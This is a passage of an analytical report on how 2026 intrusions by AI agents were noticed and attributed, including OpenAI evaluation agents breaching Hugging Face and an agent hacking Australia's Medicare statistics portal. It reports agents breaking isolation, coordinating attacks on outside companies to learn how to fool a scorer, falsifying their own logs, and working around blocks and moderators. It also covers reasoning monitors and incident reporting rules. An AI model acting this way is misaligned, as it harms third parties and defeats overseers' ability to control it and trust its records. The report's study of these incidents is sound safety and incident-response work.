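The on-call staff also had little precedent. OpenAI calls the July events the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. If staff stopped every hacking test that showed signs of hacking, they could not run the tests at all. This is a fair defence of the person who made the 27 June decision, if we consider only the alert they had.

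But OpenAI had more than one alert. The team in May saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, and the responders in June saw agents communicating and moving through the network. Either sighting alone might pass for an oddity of one experiment, but together they showed that agents in different jobs had been getting around their isolation for a month. OpenAI doesn't say whether the June responders knew about the May sighting, and there is no sign that anyone compared the two. Both sightings were made within one company, whereas the hypothetical utilities' ten files would have been harder to compare because they belonged to separate companies.

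The division of work between security staff and alignment researchers may have contributed. Security staff look for intruders and vulnerable software, while alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend. Agents leaving one another notes on a package server concern both groups, but neither is clearly responsible for handling them. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit its incident categories, and it plans to require staff to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents. Petro Rabigh had a similar gap between its engineers and its security team.

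### Whether reading the agents' reasoning would have helped

Models of this kind write out their reasoning as text before they act, and a second program can scan that text for signs of trouble. OpenAI already did this for much of its internal coding work but had monitored research jobs, such as evaluations, less closely. It claims that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

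The claim is plausible, because the agents' reasoning was often explicit. One agent wrote, "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Even a simple monitor could flag that. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring", though OpenAI's agents attacked his company, so he is hardly neutral.

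However, this is OpenAI's assessment of its own system, and METR did not examine the company's planned remedies. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't specify which activity would have triggered the alert. Its staff also knew by then what to look for, and a monitor designed after an incident will naturally do well on that incident. The company says hindsight improved its searches for this kind of behaviour in old transcripts.

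OpenAI also makes this claim only about July, and does not say that the system would have caught the first note on 12 May or the takeover of the server on 26 June. The breach at Hugging Face began on 11 July, so an alert more than a day earlier could have come as late as 10 July, two days after the agents had got back onto the internet.

A page alone would not have been enough, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI's new rules for responding may matter more than the monitor. Once paged, the teams responsible have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would not have needed a reason to stop the run; they would have been expected to pause it unless they could prove that nothing was wrong, which was impossible because the alert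 was genuine.

Such a rule burdens staff if the monitor is often wrong. OpenAI's reviewers searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour. If the monitor wrongly raised a severe alarm in 1 run in 10,000, a million runs would produce 100 false pages. Over a month, that is about three a day, some at night, each with a half-hour deadline. Staff might start to find quick reasons to dismiss alarms, as Betts would have predicted.

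A pause also doesn't help much if people use it to repair the wrong thing. OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations had already stopped once, for the rebuild in early July. When they resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't know that the agents had been communicating with one another.

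## Hugging Face, July 2026: the machine recognised, its owner unknown

Four days after OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, agents from those evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff worked out without OpenAI's help that an AI agent was running the attack, but they did not learn whose agent it was until OpenAI asked them to cancel some stolen logins.

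### A weekend inside

The agents got into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July, through the system that processes the datasets users upload. Over the weekend they collected passwords and access keys and used them to spread to several groups of internal servers. OpenAI later counted 41 machines on which the agents had run their own code and four private code repositories they had downloaded. Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday 13 July.

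Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts and separate likely intrusions from routine ones. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits this system with discovering the attack, because several alerts taken together looked like a break-in. The company published a longer, less flattering account on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several monitoring tools raised alerts during the attack, but the company did not give them enough priority or connect them while it was going on.

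Both accounts can be true if Hugging Face connected the alerts late. In its first statement, the company also announced that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. Unlike the ten utilities in the worked example, Hugging Face had all the alerts itself, yet it still took most of a weekend to connect them.

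### What the first statement got right and wrong

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had run the attack "end to end". The company thought the agents were using a framework designed for security research, but it did not know which language model the agents ran on. It suggested that someone might have jailbroken a hosted model, which means tricking a commercial service into ignoring its safety rules, or used an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without restrictions. The company said it had reported the incident to law enforcement.

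The guess about the framework was close, since the agents were taking a hacking test. Both guesses about the model were wrong. An unreleased OpenAI research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did some of it. OpenAI was running both with their usual safeguards reduced, so nobody had needed to jailbreak them.

Hugging Face said the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting. Of the four questions set out at the beginning, the company answered whether a machine chose the steps, and it admitted that it didn't know whose system it was. It did not discuss whether a person had ordered the attack, though it described the agents as "offensive tooling" that makes a long campaign cheaper to run, and the word "tooling" implies a user.

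The assumption that someone was directing the agent is understandable, because Hugging Face had never dealt with an attack like this, and an intruder that steals credentials and hides its traffic looks like a tool someone is using. Journalists made the same assumption. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, described a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking but still referred to "the attacker's agents".

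The omission mattered because the source of the attack was still active. Hugging Face had responded correctly to an intruder by closing the way in and replacing the stolen credentials. But the police had a report of a crime by an unknown hacker, and OpenAI's hacking evaluation was still running. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut them out, agents in OpenAI's research environment were taking over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. If anyone had suspected an undirected AI attack, the obvious next step would have been to ask the few companies that test such agents whether one of theirs had escaped.

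### Signs of a machine

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's account of 27 July, gives the most detailed evidence. By then OpenAI had admitted responsibility, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the account. The 16 July statement is therefore better evidence of what a victim can tell on its own, while the later account better explains why that statement was right.

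Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The actions ran from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The count begins two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' work on a machine elsewhere that they had taken over and used as a base.

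noze gives the figures by day. The agents were busiest on 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds if they spread them evenly over 24 hours. No person could type at that rate all day. A simple script could go much faster, though, and automatic scanners try the doors of every large website constantly. So the number of actions shows that the attack was automated, but it is poor evidence that an AI model was choosing the steps.

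Better evidence comes from what the agents did after they failed. Shivam points out in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that ordinary malware usually follows fixed instructions, whereas these agents seemed to decide as they went along. According to the extracts skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, most of the agents' actions led nowhere. When Hugging Face's defences blocked one channel, the agents switched to another, and they kept going back to earlier leads. They repeatedly rebuilt their tools because their sandboxes lasted only a short time and started empty.

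It is hard to think of anything except AI agents that would improvise that much at that pace. A large team of people might manage the improvisation but not the speed, while the reverse might be true of a script. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said a talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for an attack like this.

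Hugging Face may at first have mistaken some of the attacker's failures for deliberate decoys. Its July statement mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies that the attacker was trying to distract people. The later account attributes the clutter to thousands of failed attempts. An investigator used to human opponents could easily think such failures were deliberate.

The agents also took oddly little for their skill. They gained administrator-level control of servers at Hugging Face, where programmers all over the world download files. A criminal could have hidden malware in those files. Yet the company found no tampering with its public models, and the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. Bollinger and colleagues had listed great sophistication used for a trivial goal among the more telling signs of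 an AI outside human control, and this is a good example. It is not conclusive, because a spy might also have left the public files alone, and a thief might have run out of time.

Much of this evidence survived by luck. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff copied some of the agents' logs from the outside machine the agents used as a base, and could then match them against the company's records. Those records alone would have been harder to use, because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. noze reports that an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that investigators could read the rest only after they reproduced the key.

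### The models that refused to help

Nobody could read 17,600 actions by hand in a reasonable time, so Hugging Face wanted AI models to do it. It first sent the material to leading commercial models, which refused. An investigator has to submit real attack commands and hostile code, and the providers' safety filters could not tell an investigator's request from an attacker's. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic.

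Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers. The model helped to decode the agents' messages, put events in order and list the credentials the agents had touched. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the analysis sent none of the stolen credentials outside the company.

The filters exist for a good reason, because an attacker can claim to be an investigator. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models, and advised other companies to choose and test a model of their own before they need one. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the chip company Nvidia cited the case in favour of open models, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied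 that such models may in some cases help attackers more than defenders.

Few victims are as well prepared for this as Hugging Face, which works with open models every day. One reader commenting on its statement asked whether a smaller organisation without such powerful hardware would be helpless. Another replied that four small machines could run GLM-5.2. Even if that is correct, a water company would need somebody who knew how to set the model up and already suspected that a broken pump was worth investigating.

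### How the owner was found

OpenAI learned of the break-in from the public announcement. The next day, 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Neither company seems to have suspected then that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual requests in its research environment. Staff traced them to an ExploitGym evaluation and, according to OpenAI, saw no sign of a link with Hugging Face. The alert led to the answer even though it concerned separate misbehaviour. The agents had been attacking OpenAI's own systems, and the company says those attacks played no part in the earlier break-in.

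On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account on an outside storage service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up, and that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. Willison calls this exchange his favourite detail of the affair.

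The credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence. Agents had found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset, where any other attacker could have found them, and OpenAI concluded from the overlap only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The server name and the storage account were much stronger evidence, because an unrelated intruder is unlikely to have left both.

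OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the server name, or whether anybody there recognised it. If the name was already in the evidence on 16 July, Hugging Face had a clue to the model's owner when it wrote that it did not know who that was. A cautious investigator might still have hesitated to rely on the name. Attackers sometimes plant other people's traces, as the forged header in Olympic Destroyer showed, and a famous AI company would be a tempting choice for a false flag.

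*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters article by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, gives a slightly different account. It reports that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI. Its sources include Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders. This is consistent with OpenAI's date if Wolf did not count a routine customer's question. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" in the article but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

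| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after first entry |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent ran the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | The two companies find that their evidence matches | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 10 |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood publish their findings on motive | 46 |

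Hugging Face therefore took at most five days to recognise that an AI was running the attack. It may have taken only two or three, because it says it detected the intrusion in the week that began on 13 July and does not say when it first suspected an AI. Identifying the owner took nine days. Counting from the first recovered action, on 9 July, adds two days to each figure.

Those nine days could have been more dangerous if the agents had belonged to someone else. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. His example assumes that people would have known who owned the agents. A wrong guess might have been worse, and a model's nationality is a bad basis for guessing, since anyone can download an open-weight model, and Hugging Face had just used a Chinese one to defend itself.

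### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face could see what the agents had done, but it had to infer why. In its account of 27 July, it said the agent broke in to cheat on its test by stealing the solutions. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research (Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt) could read the agents' written reasoning at OpenAI, and they came to a different conclusion.

An agent passes a task in ExploitGym by submitting a flag, a piece of data meant to prove that it has broken into the target. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended, but METR found that these agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags anyway. They believed, however, that the scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended method. They hoped to find traces of other test runs at Hugging Face that would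 show them how the scoring worked and how to fool it. They seem to have cared more about learning how the scorer worked than about stealing answers.

As far as METR understands, OpenAI's scoring program never made that check, so hundreds of agents had attacked a company to learn how to get round a rule that did not exist. No victim could have guessed that motive by asking who stood to gain. Alibaba faced a similar puzzle with Tencent's agents and the zoo gate.

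Hugging Face also could not tell from outside how many attackers there were. In July it described a swarm of sandboxes, and later "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several models. OpenAI's records showed about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined quickly. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the other agents.

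METR's account is the best independent evidence about the incident, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation:

- OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that, except where the report notes it, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.
- The investigators could not put questions to the research model that did most of the hacking.
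- They could not read around 1,300 very long transcripts themselves in their short visits, so AI agents did much of the reading. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.
- METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits to having borne in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

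OpenAI twice asked the investigators back and gave them more data, and both times they revised their report substantially. That speaks well of OpenAI, but it also means that a less forthcoming developer could have left them with a worse account of the same events without lying.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so investigators should check an agent's log against records that the agent could not reach. The examples METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scoring program, not people, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications. Hugging Face's server logs were useful here because they were kept independently of the agents' own logs.

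### Whether a slower attack would have been noticed

An encouraging reading of this case is that AI-run attacks are recognisable within days. Hugging Face had no warning, no previous experience of such an attack and no help from the developer, yet it identified the right kind of attacker in its first public statement. This took nine days, compared with the months or years it took to name a culprit in the Triton, Polish and Olympic cases.

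However, the attack was about as conspicuous as an intrusion can be. Hugging Face said that its volume made it different. If the agents had spread the same 17,600 actions over eight months, they would have made about 73 a day, or about seven a day at each of ten companies. A company could easily mistake seven failed requests a day for a misconfigured program, and nobody could have said that they came too fast for a person.

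Going slowly also has disadvantages for the attacker. Stolen credentials expire or get replaced, software flaws get fixed, and the attacker may lose access to someone else's machine when the owner cleans it up. These agents found a way in after many failed attempts, and a patient agent with the same skill would still need most of those attempts. Every extra month would give somebody another chance to notice one of them and give defenders more time to improve.

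Something close to a test of this has already happened. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for weaknesses, though they saw no sign of a successful break-in. OpenAI's August report had mentioned an agent using an exposed login that day to look for a biology file, but these researchers said the probing went further than that.

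Wiedermann-Moeller made his discovery in September, about four months after the May probing. The same company had recognised the same developer's agents within five days in July, when their activity was conspicuous, but as far as the public record shows, it did not notice the quieter probing in May at all. The two episodes are not a fair comparison, because the May probing did no known damage and people look harder when something is broken. But most of the individual acts in a gradual campaign would resemble the May probing more than the July incident.

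Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the May activity a "clear warning sign" that could have helped to prevent the July attack. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said it matched the known behaviour of OpenAI's agents "to a tee", and that behaviour was known because of the July attack. The sign was clear by September, but an analyst who saw a few strange files from two ordinary user accounts in May would have had nothing to compare them with. This is the problem of hindsight that Wohlstetter described.

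The comparison suggests that the July attack made later ones easier to catch, because analysts now have a profile of these agents, as they have long had of Sandworm. Outsiders have used it to trace activity that OpenAI had not reported, so attribution need not depend on the developer alone. But a model that behaves differently might not fit the profile, and human criminals who have read the published accounts could imitate these agents.

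Identifying the owner could more easily have failed than recognising the machine. OpenAI found its agents' files because of an alert about something else, while it still had the relevant records and the staff to search them. People familiar with the company's practices told Satter and colleagues that it often runs several evaluations at once, and that these produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. The agents' messages about Hugging Face had been on OpenAI's own server since 8 July, but they were of no use until someone had a reason to read them.

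Even if OpenAI had found nothing, Hugging Face might have traced the server name back to the company. An agent running on a stolen or freely downloaded model would have left no such trail. Hugging Face could have published what it had seen from outside and waited for a developer to recognise it, but no developer would have had the rest of the evidence.

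## The Medicare portal and other intrusions disclosed by AI developers

Hugging Face knew it had an intruder, but Services Australia, the government agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, apparently noticed nothing when an OpenAI agent hacked one of its websites in June 2026. It learned of the break-in almost twelve weeks later, from an email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents involving their models, and it is unclear whether the affected organisations had noticed anything before the developers came forward.

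### An early-morning break-in

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is an ageing website where researchers look up totals, such as how often patients use a particular medical service. It holds no patient records. On 19 June, around 4 or 5 am in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending on the internet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and then turned to the Medicare portal.

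A flaw in the portal's public reporting page let the agent run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, listed the files on the server, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, taken credentials, deleted anything or set up a way to regain access.

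The portal's automatic controls refused some of the agent's requests, but Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent "found a way around those blocks". Websites routinely refuse requests, and a refusal doesn't necessarily alert anyone. Neither Albanese nor the released emails, as Information Age describes them, mention an alarm or an employee who saw the refusals. Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

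As far as the public record shows, Services Australia had no incident to explain, so it did not blame a human hacker or an ordinary fault.

The government's review may have established whether the monitoring missed the intrusion or recorded it but nobody read the record. The agency needs better sensors in the first case and people to read its existing records in the second. But the government published only the review's recommendations, apparently for national security reasons. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the full report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Outsiders can't check how the report supports that claim, given that the agency seems to have missed the break-in.

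### Where the 83 days went

OpenAI did not know about the break-in until August either. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for other misbehaviour, and its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September. The total delay was 83 days on either country's calendar, though counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email gives 84.

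OpenAI chose the 29-day delay. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and he conceded that it should have told them much sooner. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports his explanation that nobody called a minister because staff saw "a technical situation" and looked for technical people to tell. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news story, reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notification, but does not say whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

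Luck played a larger part in the first 54 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) confirms that OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing incidents after the Hugging Face revelations. Nothing about the break-in itself prompted the search. If OpenAI's agents had been less conspicuous in July, the company might have had no reason in August to reread its records from June. Symantec's researchers identified the early version of Stuxnet in a similar way, by following clues from a later, more conspicuous one.

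### "Low" impact

OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security weaknesses. In it, the company said that an OpenAI model had found and used a "security vulnerability". Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email in a routine sweep of the inbox almost 36 hours after it arrived, and after the weekend began testing whether the flaw was real.

They confirmed this on 15 September with help from penetration testers (people who attack systems to find their weaknesses). Staff escalated the incident and rated its impact as "low". That evening they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. A briefing prepared for ministers three days later still described the breach as "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications.

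The rating was a fair measure of the damage. The agent had seen file names and aggregate statistics on a website separate from the main Medicare system. But the rating did not reflect how unusual it was for an AI agent to hack a government website while doing ordinary research. Cyprus Mail says it could be the first known case of its kind.

On 19 September, nine days after the email, a member of the minister's staff asked the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, whether he had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. He had not, and replied that the first priority had been to "have it nailed down from a cyber incident perspective". The prime minister's office also learned of the breach that day.

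In the earlier cases, investigators struggled to find the cause. Services Australia learned the cause from the first message but still handled the matter mainly as a website flaw. This was sensible up to a point, because a flaw needs fixing whoever found it. However, fixing it would not stop the agent from trying other websites, and the people best placed to ask about the agent did not know it existed.

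The government's first account of the agent's other activity also looks too reassuring. When Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Marles said that the agent's contacts with three other government websites seemed "entirely normal" and involved only public information. According to Information Age's later timeline, however, the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of the three, the Institute of Health and Welfare's website. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it not public. A failed attempt to reach private data may look much like ordinary browsing to a website's owner, who sees the agent's requests but not its reasons for making them.

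### The wiki whose moderators noticed first

In another OpenAI case, people outside the company noticed the agents' activity months before OpenAI acknowledged it. DSEwiki, a German-language website for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years. OpenAI's agents then added roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, and that one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others on a backup page.

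It is unclear who the moderators thought was responsible. Spam would have been a natural guess, since automated programs have filled neglected wikis with junk for years. The 17,000 posts were easy to notice on an almost inactive website, but the moderators could see only what the agents wrote. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective pieced the episode together from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

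OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model had acted against its developers' intentions, and the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. The Next Web considers the distinction real because the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for someone else.

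But the distinction determines who gets told. A security team that discovers a break-in normally considers whom to warn, while a researcher who discovers odd behaviour may only write it up. When an agent hacks a website to get the answer to a question, that is both a break-in and odd behaviour. Services Australia treated the Medicare break-in as a security matter and contacted the AI specialists last, which was the opposite of OpenAI's choice in the wiki case.

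### Anthropic, Google, Meta and the US government

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the test environments had been misconfigured. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site where programmers download software components, and the package ran on 15 systems. It is unclear what the three organisations believed before Anthropic told them. Someone who found the package would probably have blamed criminals, who often plant hostile code on such sites.

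Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May, and the intrusions became public in September. Anthropic's incidents began a month before Gemini's, although the Ukrainian news site bzh.life (2026) calls the Gemini case the first known one of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems by itself. The site does not mention whether any of the three companies had detected the model.

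Meta disclosed a case on 5 August. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in The Indian Express, says Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents "months after the fact". The article does not describe what Meta's victim, if there was one, thought was happening.

By 25 September OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Probing a website doesn't necessarily mean getting in. Government websites are probed often, so an agency that noticed might well have taken it for routine scanning. It is unclear whether any agency noticed.

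OpenAI found a more recent case much faster. Kwon told the October hearing that the company now monitors models in training as they work, and that this had let it warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. KBC's report doesn't make clear whether the 48 hours started at the hack or at OpenAI's alarm.

| Case in 2026 | Access | Developer found it | Victim told | Made public | Who noticed first |
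|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI, as far as is known |
| DSEwiki (OpenAI) | By June | Weeks before September | Unclear | 4 September, by outside researchers | Moderators saw the posts |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Unclear |
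| Meta's case | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear |
| US government websites (OpenAI) | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | By 25 September | Unclear |
| New South Wales government (OpenAI) | Around the start of October | Soon afterwards, from live monitoring | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | Apparently OpenAI |

Medicare is the only case in the table with a date in every column, which is too little evidence to conclude that the other victims were equally unaware. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If it published how many already knew that something had happened, and what they had thought it was, that would be far better evidence about misattribution than any single case.

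### Whether victims had anything to notice

These cases may be weak evidence about a campaign of sabotage, because most of the agents seem to have done little damage. The Medicare agent left one small test file on an old website. An agency could reasonably miss that file and still notice when a pump stopped working. A gradual attack on infrastructure has to cause outages and breakdowns, which lead to repair tickets and customer complaints.

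This is a good objection to using the Medicare case as an example of misattribution. It shows that an intrusion can go unnoticed, whereas the engineers at Natanz and Petro Rabigh could not have overlooked their broken centrifuges and halted plant.

The objection is weaker against the early stages of an attack. The Medicare agent could make a server carry out its instructions, which is the kind of access it would need to cause damage, but it only looked around. A saboteur would also have to look around first. If the victim misses that stage, nothing will seem to connect the breakdown weeks later to an intrusion, and engineers will begin with the part that failed. Investigators could still find the intrusion by searching the logs, but they can misread what they find. When the Illinois water utility searched its logs after a pump failed, it found activity by a contractor who had done nothing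 wrong.

Repeated intrusions would also give the victims more chances to notice something. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each victim independently has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a brief intrusion. The probability that at least one notices is about 55 per cent if an agent enters 40 organisations (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) and about 87 per cent if it enters 100. But an organisation that noticed would see a single minor break-in, with no sign of the others. It would probably suspect a criminal or a security researcher, since researchers often create a harmless file to prove that a flaw is real.

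Developers can search their own records for many victims at once, which the victims cannot do. One search of OpenAI's records found both the Australian websites and organisations in other countries, because its agents had visited all of them. Such a search is expensive. In the week before the October hearing, according to Information Age, OpenAI said it was using around 7,000 GPUs, at more than $500,000 a day, to review about 50 petabytes of data. That is about 200 times as many chips as the 35 that would be enough to run 700 agents under the earlier assumptions.

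Even a thorough search can miss intrusions, and the public has to rely on the developer's word about what the search found. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. This finding is reassuring if the search would have caught a case like the Medicare one, in which the agent was doing research rather than taking a hacking test.

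### What a duty to report could change

AI developers are still largely free to decide whether to tell victims about an intrusion. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the Australian inquiry that notifying anyone was up to them, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

OpenAI published its rules for reporting incidents on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six incidents. The Medicare break-in was not among them, although the company had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Under the framework, any employee can flag an incident, but OpenAI's technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. An Australian official quoted news coverage that gave the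 deadlines as six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation.

Victims may want to delay publication too. When McDonald learned of these deadlines, he said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare breach "without mutual agreement". He may have had good reasons, such as giving his staff time to fix the flaw. But other agencies depended on the news to check their own websites, so a rule requiring developers to tell only the victim could leave those agencies uninformed.

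Australia plans to make AI incident reporting compulsory. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The recommendation covers misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents carried out by agents, which would make it harder for a developer to avoid reporting a case like DSEwiki by calling it a research finding. The government also wants a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly". The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date.

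California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the incident types it defines require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a break-in at a statistics website would probably not qualify.

A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident can shorten only the second part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within three days, and had discovered the breach on 12 August, the email would have arrived on 15 August, still 57 days after the break-in. If live monitoring had led to a warning within 48 hours of the access, the email would have arrived by 21 June. Either would be a great improvement for a gradual attack that lasts eight months, but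 most of the time saved would come from looking for intrusions sooner.

A badly designed reporting duty might even discourage companies from looking for intrusions, since they would have to report what they found and could be punished for it. Australia is considering an offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, which would make it riskier to remain ignorant. HeadTopics also reports that companies that notify the government promptly can expect some protection from penalties. The two measures would complement each other, but whether lawyers advise developers to search more or less will depend on the details.

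Independent investigators could help check whether the developer had searched properly if they could see its records. The planned regulator would require companies to allow independent checks of their models, but testing a model this year will not show which websites it entered last year. An inspector would need the logs of past runs to find that out. The Nightingale Collective could study the DSEwiki case without OpenAI's permission only because the wiki kept its edit history, and nobody outside could do the same with the Medicare server.

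The review of the Medicare case was not independent in this sense because, according to Bot Mutiny, the agencies that took part included Services Australia, whose monitoring was in question. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

A reporting duty would also do little about an agent running on a stolen or freely downloaded model, since the model's developer may have no records to report. Where records exist, the contents of the notice matter as much as its speed. A water company that had attributed three pump failures to wear could check its logs against a notice that gave the times, the addresses and the commands the agent had sent, but could do little with a public statement that some model had behaved unexpectedly.

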